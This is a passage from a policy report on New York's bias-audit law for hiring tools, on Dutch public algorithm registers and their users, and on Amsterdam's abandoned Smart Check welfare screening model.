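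They then tested the official measure on data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those who scored at least 50. The data covered 77,460 candidates whose sex and ethnicity were known. Checking each model for both characteristics gave 20 comparisons in which the median might produce a different answer from the company's cutoff.

In four cases, the median and the real cutoff put a group's ratio on opposite sides of 0.8. In three of them, the ratio was at least 0.8 at the median but lower at the real cutoff. One was a near tie for Black candidates, at 0.800 and 0.786. The other two were more serious, and both involved candidates of two or more races, whose ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.75 with one model and from 0.88 to 0.78 with another. In the fourth case, the median gave a false alarm for Asian candidates, whose ratio was just below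 0.8 at the median but 0.91 at the real cutoff.

So the median was right in 16 of 20 comparisons, which is better than the invented example suggests. But this was an easy test, because the company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale. The median is very little help in judging an employer that interviews only the top 5 percent.

Employees of Holistic AI wrote the paper. Their company produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so they were criticising a measure that it would have to use. They accept that no single measure can detect every kind of bias, and that an auditor who knows the employer's cutoff should test that one. The employer knows its cutoff, but the law doesn't require it to disclose it.

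### Where auditors get their data, and who pays them

Because the arithmetic is easy, much of an auditor's work is persuading people to hand over data. *Auditing Work* has the best account of this. It draws on interviews with 17 people, including auditors and others involved, between July 2023 and January 2024. Not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part.

The vendor often holds the data and has no duty to cooperate. One interviewee called the vendor the "only adversarial or third party" and had to be aggressive to get the records. Other interviewees ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their customers. Some clients released only a little data at first and gave full access after early results revealed a problem.

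Clients could also be hard to convince. One auditor compared the process to the stages of grief, starting with a client who insisted that the auditor must have received the wrong data. Other auditors had clients who did not record sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible. A tool can still favour men when sex is not recorded, but the missing data prevents anyone from finding out.

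Some auditors filled such gaps by guessing applicants' race and sex from their names, which the rules forbid. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report based on the same interviews, quotes an auditor whose client had no data on sex and assumed an even split at every stage. Under that assumption, an audit can't show a disparity between women and men. If 1,000 people apply and 200 advance, the client counts 500 women and 500 men among the applicants and 100 of each among those who advance. Even if all 200 were men, both rates would be 20 percent and the ratio would be 1.

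A more independent auditor might have refused such data, but the law sets a weak standard for independence. It requires no expertise, so as JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144* points out, in theory anyone without ties to the tool, the employer or the vendor can claim to be an auditor. Many of the interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had early audits done in-house, arguing that another of their own departments counted as independent.

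The auditors disagreed about how closely they should work with clients. One said that working closely with them improved the data and therefore the audit. Others thought that an auditor who gives advice is no longer an auditor, so some of them declined the title and sold help with preparing for an audit instead. An auditor who never talks to the client's engineers may not understand the data, but one who advised the client last year may end up evaluating their own advice. Unlike the rules for financial auditors, New York's rules leave this decision to the auditors, who are paid by the clients.

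Payment by clients creates a further problem. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), all from the auditing firm BABL AI, warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to give it a favourable result. They think strict independence standards become a business risk for an auditor, because clients can go to a less strict competitor.

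Gerchick and colleagues, citing BABL AI's audits of software from the company Eightfold, found that one auditor declared whether a tool had "passed" various standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. It is hard to tell from outside whether the tests were too easy, or whether clients whose tools failed kept the results private or fixed the tools before publishing an audit.

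Some clients paid for audits but never posted them, either because they feared lawsuits or because they were waiting to see whether the city would enforce the law at all. An interviewee with experience at a vendor told Groves that everyone was scared to publish a ratio below 0.8, since it was "basically grounds for a lawsuit". None of the interviews produced a count of the withheld audits, and the auditors may remember the awkward clients best. But the accounts are fairly credible, because the interviewees were describing their own customers and would rather not draw attention to them.

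### The auditors' defence

Auditors mostly supported the law's aim, but few claimed that it worked well. Their strongest argument is that it made companies run a defined test. Interviewees praised the procedure as straightforward, and one told Groves that the law was among the few policies to specify a metric, which had started a useful debate about metrics. The work of Filippi and colleagues supports that view. They could show exactly where the median fails because New York's rules specified it, and they could not have criticised a law that only asked employers to "assess fairness" as precisely.

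An auditor in the same report urged clients to audit software used only early in hiring, which Local Law 144 may not cover, because it affects who is left for the later stages. The law gave auditors a reason to raise this with clients, even when the client decided that it was exempt.

Auditors also think the required calculation can be the core of a better audit. Lam and colleagues describe the "criterion audit" that their firm has used for New York clients since 2022. It has 14 criteria in three parts. In the first part, auditors check the calculation of the impact ratios, including the choice of data, the definition of success and statistical significance. In the second, they check whether the company has put someone in charge of the risk of bias, with the power to get the product changed. In the third, they check whether the company has identified how bias might arise.

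The parts can inform one another. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters see candidates in pages and mostly contact those on the first page, the auditor should ask how many candidates from each group reach that page, because a ratio at the median would not show this. An auditor who follows this through answers the objection that the official audit ignores how employers use the tool.

The weakness is that the company runs the tests and the auditor checks its evidence. Lam and colleagues argue that this keeps the auditor independent, since people are poor judges of tests they ran themselves. They admit that direct testing by the auditor would protect better against rubber-stamping. Even when a thorough audit gives a bad result, a New York employer can keep using the tool.

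Galdon Clavell and González Sendino welcome the law as an important step towards standard independent audits and a precedent for other places. Like BABL AI, their company sells audits, and several people interviewed for *Auditing Work* earned more from advice and training than from audits. They may still be right about the benefits inside companies, but *Auditing Work* found no sign that results for applicants had much influence on how the audits were done. One interviewee, who helped companies prepare for audits, cared about candidates but did not think it was the firm's job to meet their needs as well as the client's.

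### Ten proposed repairs

Gerchick and colleagues end with ten recommendations for future laws. Each one answers a fault that they had run into themselves.

| Recommendation | Fault it would cure |
|---|---|
| 1. A central public archive, and a standard web address on every employer's site | Audits take hundreds of hours to find |
| 2. Old audits stay online when new ones appear | New reports overwrite old figures |
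| 3. One machine-readable format, with the tool's version, date of first use and period of the data | Reports omit basic facts and are hard to compare |
| 4. Tests for more groups, covering for example age, disability and pregnancy | Audits ignore every kind of bias except race and sex |
| 5. Fuller access to the system for auditors | Auditors depend on what clients and vendors choose to release |
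| 6. Results for applicants of unknown race or sex, and a range for each ratio | A single figure hides the missing data |
| 7. An account of how the auditor collected and combined the data, and measures that reflect real cutoffs | Pooling, silent duplicates and the median conceal what one employer does |
| 8. Published rules for an auditor's overall verdict | Auditors and vendors make sweeping claims on weak evidence |
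| 9. The names of those who reviewed the results, and how the employer decides what to do about them | Nobody is visibly responsible for acting on an audit |
| 10. Registration of a proper audit before a tool goes into use, with monitoring and clear penalties | Employers lose little by publishing nothing |

The first three would be the easiest to adopt and would save researchers a great deal of time, but they would not make the audits more accurate, because archiving an audit does not check its data. The sixth and seventh would most help readers judge a tool. With a range for each ratio, the employer's real cutoff and the employer's share of the data, a statistician could assess how a particular company treats applicants, which is seldom possible now.

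The eighth recommendation, to set rules for verdicts, responds to claims made about some audits. One dashboard, for software from the vendor Beamery, showed every result in green for "clear", although the audit had used only test data. Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version seems to have left out how many people were in each group. Rules for verdicts would stop such claims, but they could make opinion shopping worse, since a formal pass is worth more to a client than a table of ratios. A law that adopts this recommendation therefore also needs some control over who may be an auditor, which the researchers mention but do not include in their ten recommendations.

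For that control, Groves suggests a public register of certified auditors, like the one for chartered accountants in England and Wales. Lam and colleagues list government selection of auditors among the possible safeguards, which would go further because clients couldn't shop around for an auditor. They also favour barring auditors from selling other services to audit clients and making them legally liable for giving false assurance.

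The fifth recommendation would help honest auditors more than it would stop dishonest ones. In the version the researchers describe, an auditor could run any test on the vendor's system remotely, without seeing its trade secrets. An auditor who wants a good result could still choose easy tests. As a check, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that the regulator pick a small share of audited systems at random and run them alongside the developers and auditors, to see whether the submitted data match what the systems do. Even a few such inspections could deter people from inventing an equal split of men and women.

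That would require a regulator whose staff can understand an audit. State auditors found DCWP's reviews of bias audits inadequate, according to DCI Consulting, an auditor whose own work the agency would have to examine. Gerchick and colleagues think even all ten of their recommendations would probably not be enough to make audits effective.

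## Who uses the registers, and what they change inside government

A register could make a government more accountable in two ways. Outsiders might use the entries to question an agency, or the agency might become more careful because it has to keep the list, even if nobody reads it. There is little sign that outsiders use the registers much. The second effect is more plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from officials describing their own work.

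Nearly all of the evidence comes from the Netherlands. Helsinki does not seem to have published visitor figures or a study of its register's users, so it is hard to say whether residents read it.

### What the expected readers think

*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) is the study that deals most directly with both effects. Nieuwenhuizen, a researcher at Utrecht University, interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that keep registers, and the others came from oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs, the groups with the most professional reason to read one.

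Nieuwenhuizen found that public organisations are selective about what they disclose, and that neither the watchdogs nor the oversight authorities currently find the registers useful, but that registers could make agencies use algorithms more responsibly, partly through a "potential disciplining effect". Nieuwenhuizen concludes that registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations that fill them in.

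The finding about usefulness damages the case for registers, because supporters were counting on these expert readers. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common an opinion is, but residents probably didn't find the entries more useful than the professionals did.

*AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), an earlier talk on the same research, explains some of the dissatisfaction. It presented interim results from 20 interviews, with six responsible managers, seven people from oversight authorities and seven from watchdogs. Interviewees complained that the registers had no clear goal, no defined audience and no one monitoring them. One recalled that the original aim was to let citizens check that there was no unlawful discrimination. The aim had since become "more transparency", which was too vague to determine what an entry should contain.

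A register entry needs results for different groups of people if it is meant to reveal discrimination, but a name and a one-sentence description are enough if it only has to let a regulator know that a system exists. The interviewees also wanted different information. One said it could be useful just to know whether algorithms were being used at all, while another wanted to know what checks an agency had built in and when it would stop using the system.

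Rotterdam's register has the same problem. *The map is not the territory* (2025), an anonymous workshop paper, reports that auditors and scholars found the register both too technical and not technical enough, and that the city's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom the register was meant to inform. The paper suggests treating a register as a map that directs each reader to more detailed information. A resident could follow a link to the objection procedure, and an engineer a link to the code. That would help only where the agency has written the documents and is willing to share them.

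The Dutch interior ministry heard similar complaints from users of the national register. *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a user study by ICTU, a foundation that runs digital projects for the government, draws on interviews with 50 people. A researcher from the register's own team conducted them in May and June 2023. Twenty-seven people were pleased with the register as an initiative, but 28 thought it was not yet very useful. Thirty-one had the impression that its goals and audiences were unclear and that it was not achieving any of its possible goals. The researcher did not ask everyone every question, so more people may have shared these views.

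Some problems were easy to fix. Many interviewees could not find the page listing all the algorithms without help, and a search for "parkeren", Dutch for "to park", returned nothing, while "parkeer" returned results. Thirteen people had a more fundamental complaint. They wanted the code itself, and one compared reading a description to buying a car without driving it. Many already had the code of a Rotterdam algorithm, which suggests that the specialists had better sources than the register.

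### How many residents know about the register

In May 2023, almost three years after Amsterdam opened its register, the city's research department surveyed residents about it for Gemeente Amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*. The department sent the survey to 200 randomly chosen members of its existing panel, and 99 completed it. Of these, 94 percent had never heard of the register, and about half had not known that the city used algorithms.

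A sample of 99 is small, but 94 percent is still a large majority after allowing for sampling error. The true figure for Amsterdam may be even higher, since people who join a city panel and finish a survey on algorithms are probably more interested in the subject than other residents.

After reading a short explanation, 39 percent of respondents said they would use the register and 45 percent were unsure. This is weak evidence of demand, because many respondents still didn't understand what the register contained, and saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to using it. One respondent made the more useful comment that the register would help only someone who already knew an algorithm had contributed to a decision.

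Fifty-seven percent of the respondents cared whether the city used an algorithm to make a decision, and 68 percent were at least somewhat interested in giving their views. But 40 percent did not feel able to do so at all. Some thought nothing could change once the city had adopted a system, and one wanted to leave the matter to the city council.

Figures for the national register also suggest a small readership. State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen told parliament in July 2023 that the site had received just over 10,000 visitors since it opened in December 2022, or about 400 a week, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)* (2023). The count left out the separate registers that Amsterdam and the benefits agency UWV ran at the time. That rate equals about 21,000 visitors a year in a country of nearly 18 million people, and some of them must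 have been officials checking their own entries.

The count doesn't show how many of the visitors were experts, and the government does not seem to have published a newer one. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations as of 5 June 2026, but doesn't give visitor numbers. Digital Government reported that the interior ministry's target for 2026 is 1,600 descriptions. An entry counts towards that target even if nobody opens it.

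### What ten people made of two entries

A small panel in 2023 tested what happens when people do read an entry. Justid, the information service of the Dutch justice system, had asked Open State to assess its register, which then held two algorithms. Ten people went through both entries on their own devices and a shared screen (Vos-Goedhart, *Transparante Algoritmen bij Justid*, 2023). Half came from the province around Amsterdam, and several worked in government or technology, so they were probably better prepared than most readers.

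One algorithm sends notifications when a prisoner is about to be released or go on leave. The other checks a person's details against a criminal justice database, then links them to an existing record or creates a new one. The panel's most common criticism was that the texts did not seem written for citizens. The entries used unexplained abbreviations and English terms such as "rule based", and one referred readers to an article of law instead of listing the personal data the algorithm used. Some participants felt that Justid was justifying its use of algorithms rather than answering their questions.

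However, the first entry's plain description gave the ordinary readers on the panel a specific practice to object to. They were reassured to learn that staff check the notifications to victims and mayors, but shocked that notifications to municipalities, the child protection service and the probation service go out without a human check.

The panel's participants could not find out how to object. The entry did not explain how people could see their own data or have a mistake corrected, and the contact link did not work. Justid could fix all of this easily. It would be harder to supply the verdicts of outside experts, such as the data protection authority or the national ombudsman, which the participants also asked for. They knew they could not judge the systems themselves and wanted to know whether someone competent had.

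### Journalists, councillors and courts

The best-documented journalistic use of the national register was a story about its failings. On 19 June 2023, the public broadcaster NOS reported that the register revealed hardly anything about the government's algorithms, and its headline quoted a description of the register as a sham. Three days later, two members of parliament put questions to Van Huffelen. By 5 July, Van Huffelen could report that some organisations had filled in blank fields and that others, including the city of Utrecht, had promised to do so.

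In this case outsiders read the register, complained and got a response, as its supporters hope will happen. The agencies improved their paperwork, but Van Huffelen did not mention any change to an algorithm in her answers.

The members of parliament also raised a more serious matter, a foreign ministry algorithm that used nationality to estimate the risk posed by visa applicants. They asked whether the register should reveal such uses of data. Van Huffelen agreed that it should show what data an algorithm uses, and pointed out that it had a field for this. She had no figure for how many high-risk algorithms central government was using when asked, but hoped the register would eventually provide one.

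Journalists have kept pressing ministries to fill the register. According to an internal note from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), the television programme Nieuwsuur had sent it questions about the register's contents, and several other ministries had received questions too. Such reporting can lead ministries to list more systems without changing any of them.

Court rulings that rely on a register entry are hard to find. Councillors may well read entries before a meeting without leaving any trace, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of non-use for them than for courts.

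Councillors are poorly placed to use what they read in the registers. Municipalities and other decentralised authorities use most of the AI systems in the Dutch public sector, according to *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024). Elected representatives, local auditors, ombudsmen and the media are supposed to check these systems, but have limited capacity and expertise. In the report's surveys, councillors doubted that they knew enough about AI. A better-written register would save them some time, but someone would still have to ask follow-up questions and understand the answers.

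### Whether keeping a register disciplines an agency

In their talk, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet explain how registration might improve an agency's conduct. Van Vliet, who works for the Dutch police, studied six government organisations and described their registration work in six steps. An organisation lists its algorithms, classifies their risks, documents them internally, reviews the texts, publishes them and keeps them up to date. During the early steps, a department may discover that it runs software nobody is responsible for, or that a tool it thought harmless affects people's benefits.

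The register helps more when teams consider it early. Some people in the six organisations saw it as only the last step, while others saw it as a way to govern their algorithms. If a team knows from the start that it must describe its tests for bias, it can plan the tests and redesign the system if it fails them. If it learns of the requirement a week before launch, it will be tempted to write something vague.

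People interviewed for the research linked registers to greater awareness, better decisions and compliance with the rules. One thought that visibility keeps civil servants alert and predicted that this "would also apply to algorithms", but did not report seeing that effect. Another had seen organisations that wanted a register but did not provide the time or money to maintain it, so it became "a kind of token gesture".

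Kari Spijker, who works on algorithm governance at the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which enforces competition law, has given a more concrete account. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), Spijker said that registration had forced the ACM to ask what it counted as an algorithm. It had also prompted the ACM to update and expand its internal list and to ask whether its systems were "up to standard". The ACM had 15 algorithms in the national register at the time and expected to add more.

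This account comes from the agency itself, on a government website that promotes the register. Spijker and the board member Martijn Ridderbos do not name any system that the ACM changed or withdrew. They say the ACM describes some algorithms only in broad terms because companies could otherwise work out how to avoid detection. That is a reasonable worry for a regulator, but it means outsiders have to trust the ACM about the systems it considers most sensitive.

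The ACM set up a special taskforce for data and algorithms in early 2023, about a year before it began working with the national register, and is now turning the taskforce into a full directorate. These specialists would probably have drawn up a better inventory without the register, so the register may be getting credit for their work. It may have helped by giving them a deadline and a reason to ask other departments for information, but that is a smaller effect.

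The register's effect is just as hard to isolate in Amsterdam. The city's Lisette Kalshoven told Digital Government that openness pushes an organisation to stay critical of its own algorithms. But in 2020, the year it launched its register, the city also developed a governance framework with checks for privacy, bias and legality. If its algorithms have improved since then, those checks may be the main reason.

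Still, the registers probably have some effect inside government. Open State found in 2024 that government organisations lacked knowledge of their algorithms and control over them, so even a basic inventory could teach them a good deal. ICTU's interviewees also said that registration raised awareness inside organisations. Nobody has established how often that awareness leads to a better system.

In a reply to the Dutch senate, a minister said that filling the register would involve testing high-risk and impactful algorithms, including with a privacy assessment and a human rights test. The entries don't show that this testing became routine, since very few of them reported a human rights assessment in December 2024. But agencies may have done more tests than they reported, since ICTU's interviewees knew of completed data protection assessments that were missing from the entries.

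### What would show a real effect

The most convincing evidence would be a system that an agency changed or withdrew while preparing to register it, and a document from the time that gives registration as the reason. An official might write that the department could not publish an entry until it had removed postcodes from a fraud model. A withdrawal alone would not be enough, because agencies also drop software that is expensive or doesn't work. The same question of motive applies to Amsterdam's decision to abandon Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications.

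If an agency scraps a system before registering it, the system may never appear in the register, so outsiders could miss the register's greatest successes. To find such cases, researchers would need internal inventories and meeting minutes, or interviews with the staff who built the systems.

Researchers could also compare agencies that joined the Dutch register with similar ones that stayed out. The number of affiliated organisations rose from 471 in July 2025 to 513 in June 2026. For both groups, researchers could count how many algorithms each organisation tested, altered or stopped in the year before and the year after the 42 additional organisations joined. If the newcomers changed more systems only after joining, registration would be a likely cause. Careful agencies may be quicker to join a voluntary register, so the comparison would have to account for their earlier behaviour.

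It would help to separate the effect of keeping a list from the effect of publishing it. Most of what the ACM describes came from its internal inventory, which it could have made in private. If agencies with private inventories improve their systems just as much, that would be a good reason to require every agency to keep one, but the improvement would not be a benefit of publication. Publication might do some harm if officials spend time making the text safe to publish instead of improving the system.

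The interior ministry has asked the government's audit service to examine the entries. The service could also ask each organisation which algorithms it changed or stopped because of registration, and request supporting documents.

### Why a general description seldom helps one person

In Amsterdam's survey, 90 percent of respondents wanted to be able to contest a decision the city made with an algorithm, while far fewer wanted to help design an algorithm. Someone contesting a decision has to show what went wrong in a single case, but a register describes how a system treats people in general.

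Suppose a city cuts a woman's benefit because software put her March earnings at €2,400. She had earned €1,200, but her employer had reported the payment twice. She might learn from the register that the city compares benefit records with wage data, but she couldn't learn from it that the software was used on her file, that the March figure was wrong, or that the official relied on it. With that figure and a payslip, she could win her case without knowing how the software works.

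More technical detail would not solve this. If the entry disclosed that 5 percent of the software's warnings are false, she still wouldn't know whether hers was one of them, and the city could reply that the other 95 percent are correct. Compact also distinguishes general transparency from an answer to the question "Why is my request denied?"

She would also have to find the right entry. Amsterdam's register had 69 entries in June 2026, Utrecht's had 45 and The Hague's had 43. Several algorithms may contribute to one decision, along with officials who accept or ignore their results. This may be why 20 of ICTU's 50 interviewees wondered whether a register should describe the whole chain of decisions instead of individual algorithms.

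General descriptions are more useful for challenging a system as a whole. If an entry shows that a model uses nationality, a lawyer can argue that nobody should be subject to the model, whether or not it made a mistake about their client. An entry that lists the input data can also help people decide which of their own records to request. These uses usually require a lawyer or a campaign group, and a person who has just lost a benefit may have neither.

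For everyone else, the letter announcing the decision is a better place for the information. Eight of ICTU's interviewees wanted such letters to refer to the specific algorithms that had contributed to the decision, and 13 wanted to be able to trace how a system had used their data. Dutch administrative law already has rules on how public bodies must give reasons for their decisions. A government discussion paper, *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, warns that algorithms can make it unclear which rules or facts a decision is based on.

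Members of parliament have asked the government to work out, with the data protection authority, how to tell people whenever software has helped select them for a check, and how they can object or complain. An agency could link to the register entry in that notice. Recipients would then have a reason to read the entry, which hardly any of the residents in Amsterdam's survey had been given.

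## How Amsterdam came to drop its welfare screening model

Outsiders influenced at least one algorithm in Amsterdam's register. Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was a model for choosing which social assistance applications the city should investigate. The city started designing it in 2019, altered it after residents' representatives objected, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and dropped it that November. The register entry seems to have contributed little to the outsiders' influence, because they had learned about the model in other ways.

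Journalists from the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the model together. Their main article is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and the test results are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gives its own account in *Slimme Check* (2024), on its research website, Openresearch.amsterdam.

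### What the model was supposed to improve

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each application for social assistance and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may wait longer for their money while they are investigated. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city, gave journalists.

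Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that catching errors early can also help applicants, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. An internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

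The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what raised a score. The final version had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. Amsterdam's older Fraud Scorecard had counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

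The training data came from people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, so the model could learn the caseworkers' prejudices. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, while Lighthouse Reports says caseworkers normally flagged around 7 percent. A model trained on data with far too many problem cases is likely to flag too many people.

### The Participatieraad's objections

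In late 2021 the project team presented Smart Check to the Participatieraad, an advisory council of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, some of them on benefits. The team explained the model's purpose, data and variables, the bias analysis, and how staff would use the model, then answered questions. Two more meetings followed.

In March 2022 the Participatieraad advised the city to stop. It considered the use of birth year as a sign of fraud discriminatory. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and it objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The 3 percent figure makes the privacy argument look a little stronger than it is, because Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, but the city would still have processed the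 data of a great many people who had done nothing wrong.

The team removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, used fewer variables overall and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it carried on. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. The Participatieraad could only advise, and its members stopped taking part.

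Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participatieraad, told the journalists that everyone on it had been against the model. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that its members would ever have supported the model, because they feared another scandal. That may be true, but their advice improved the model. They also asked whether the city should have such a system at all, a question that Cath and Jansen think registers discourage.

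### What the bias tests found

In May 2022 the city tested its first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
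| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch person's application was more often a mistake. The results differed because a smaller share of Dutch applicants' applications needed investigating, about 47 percent compared with 60 percent for the others, as inferred from the figures. When groups differ like this, narrowing the gap on one measure can widen it on another.

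The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before replacing them with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

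To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave cases that had deserved investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western applicants and problem cases, and the gap almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

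The correction dealt only with nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who was advising the city, had warned officials in writing that the model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

### Two accounts of the pilot

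The city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The city says the pilot ran from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. Their accounts also differ on how well the model performed.

According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot did well on the chosen metrics, and the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Only the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists found that the model led to more investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick out applications that deserved one. They also found that it was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and that it had become more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people.

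| Who did the sorting | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. The city's account describes a fall in the number of false positives, which doesn't fit with more investigations and an almost unchanged success rate. Suppose the old method led to 100 investigations, of which 52 found nothing, and the model led to 130, of which 66 found nothing. The share of needless investigations would have fallen slightly, from 52 to 51 percent, but 14 more people would have been investigated needlessly. The city could have counted this as a success, because the pilot's goal was to reduce the proportion of false positives.

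The journalists' version is more convincing because they published their figures and code, while the city's account contains no figures for the pilot. But their evidence isn't fully independent. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The journalists also couldn't exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

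Neither side had an ideal comparison between the model and the caseworkers. According to the main article, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but according to the methodology, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' sorting. If the methodology is right, any comparison with the old method involves different applicants from an earlier period.

The journalists and the city may disagree less about bias than it seems, since the journalists could correctly report a gap while the city correctly said that it couldn't tell whether the model discriminated. For example, if 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, it would have wrongly flagged about 22 percent more women than men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time.

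### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city stop using Smart Check. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the project wanted more time to improve the model, perhaps another 12 months. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination.

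A city council committee received the final evaluation in February 2024. The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for a technical session, where councillors discussed the model and how to establish bias. On 17 April the council agreed with the alderman. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The public register entry is the weakest explanation for why Amsterdam dropped the model. The city submitted the entry in spring 2023, a year after the Participatieraad had told the city to stop. De Zwart had seen the plans in February as an adviser, councillors heard about the pilot from the city in March, and the journalists used a public records request. None of them reported finding Smart Check through the register. The prospect of publication may have made the team more careful, but the journalists describe the city as ready to go public because its tests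 had gone well.

The detailed information the city gave the Participatieraad mattered more. Its members could object to the use of year of birth because the team had shown them the model's variables and answered their questions. The city's guide to this kind of consultation, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, cites Smart Check and argues that going into depth with one group helps its members understand complex issues. The Participatieraad changed the model but could not stop it.

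The bias tests gave Groot Wassink a reason to stop. Without them, he would have had only general worries to weigh against the team's hopes. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. It suspended that model only after outside scrutiny. But de Koning knew the results of Amsterdam's tests and still wanted to continue, so the tests did not settle the matter.

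Hardly any model could meet Groot Wassink's demand for certainty. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to completely prevent discrimination in algorithms, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened. The caseworkers couldn't meet that standard either, so stopping was a political judgement about which risks the city should take.

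Amsterdam probably dropped the model mainly because a politician who answered to an elected council could refuse it. Groot Wassink later explained that if the pilot had shown enormous bias, "there would have been parties who would have rightly criticized me". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes mounting political pressure before the city dropped the model. This is close to Floridi's idea that officials behave better when someone may be watching, but the people Groot Wassink worried about were councillors with power over his job. The child benefit scandal had already shown how badly such a mistake could damage a government.

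Even so, the council's control was limited. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, complained that after years of work on the model, the city had informed the council about the pilot rather than asking it to vote. The man who stopped Smart Check was also responsible for the department running it, so the cancellation was partly the operator's own decision. The Participatieraad's success in getting variables removed is a clearer case of oversight.

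After dropping the model, the city went back to the caseworkers whose bias it had measured, so applicants did not get a fair process. In a 2024 draft letter, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink acknowledged that the city couldn't prevent human bias and announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks can reveal errors among people nobody suspected, and so show whether caseworkers suspect the right people. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times. An algorithm register doesn't help with oversight of caseworkers because it covers only the software.

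### What remains in the register

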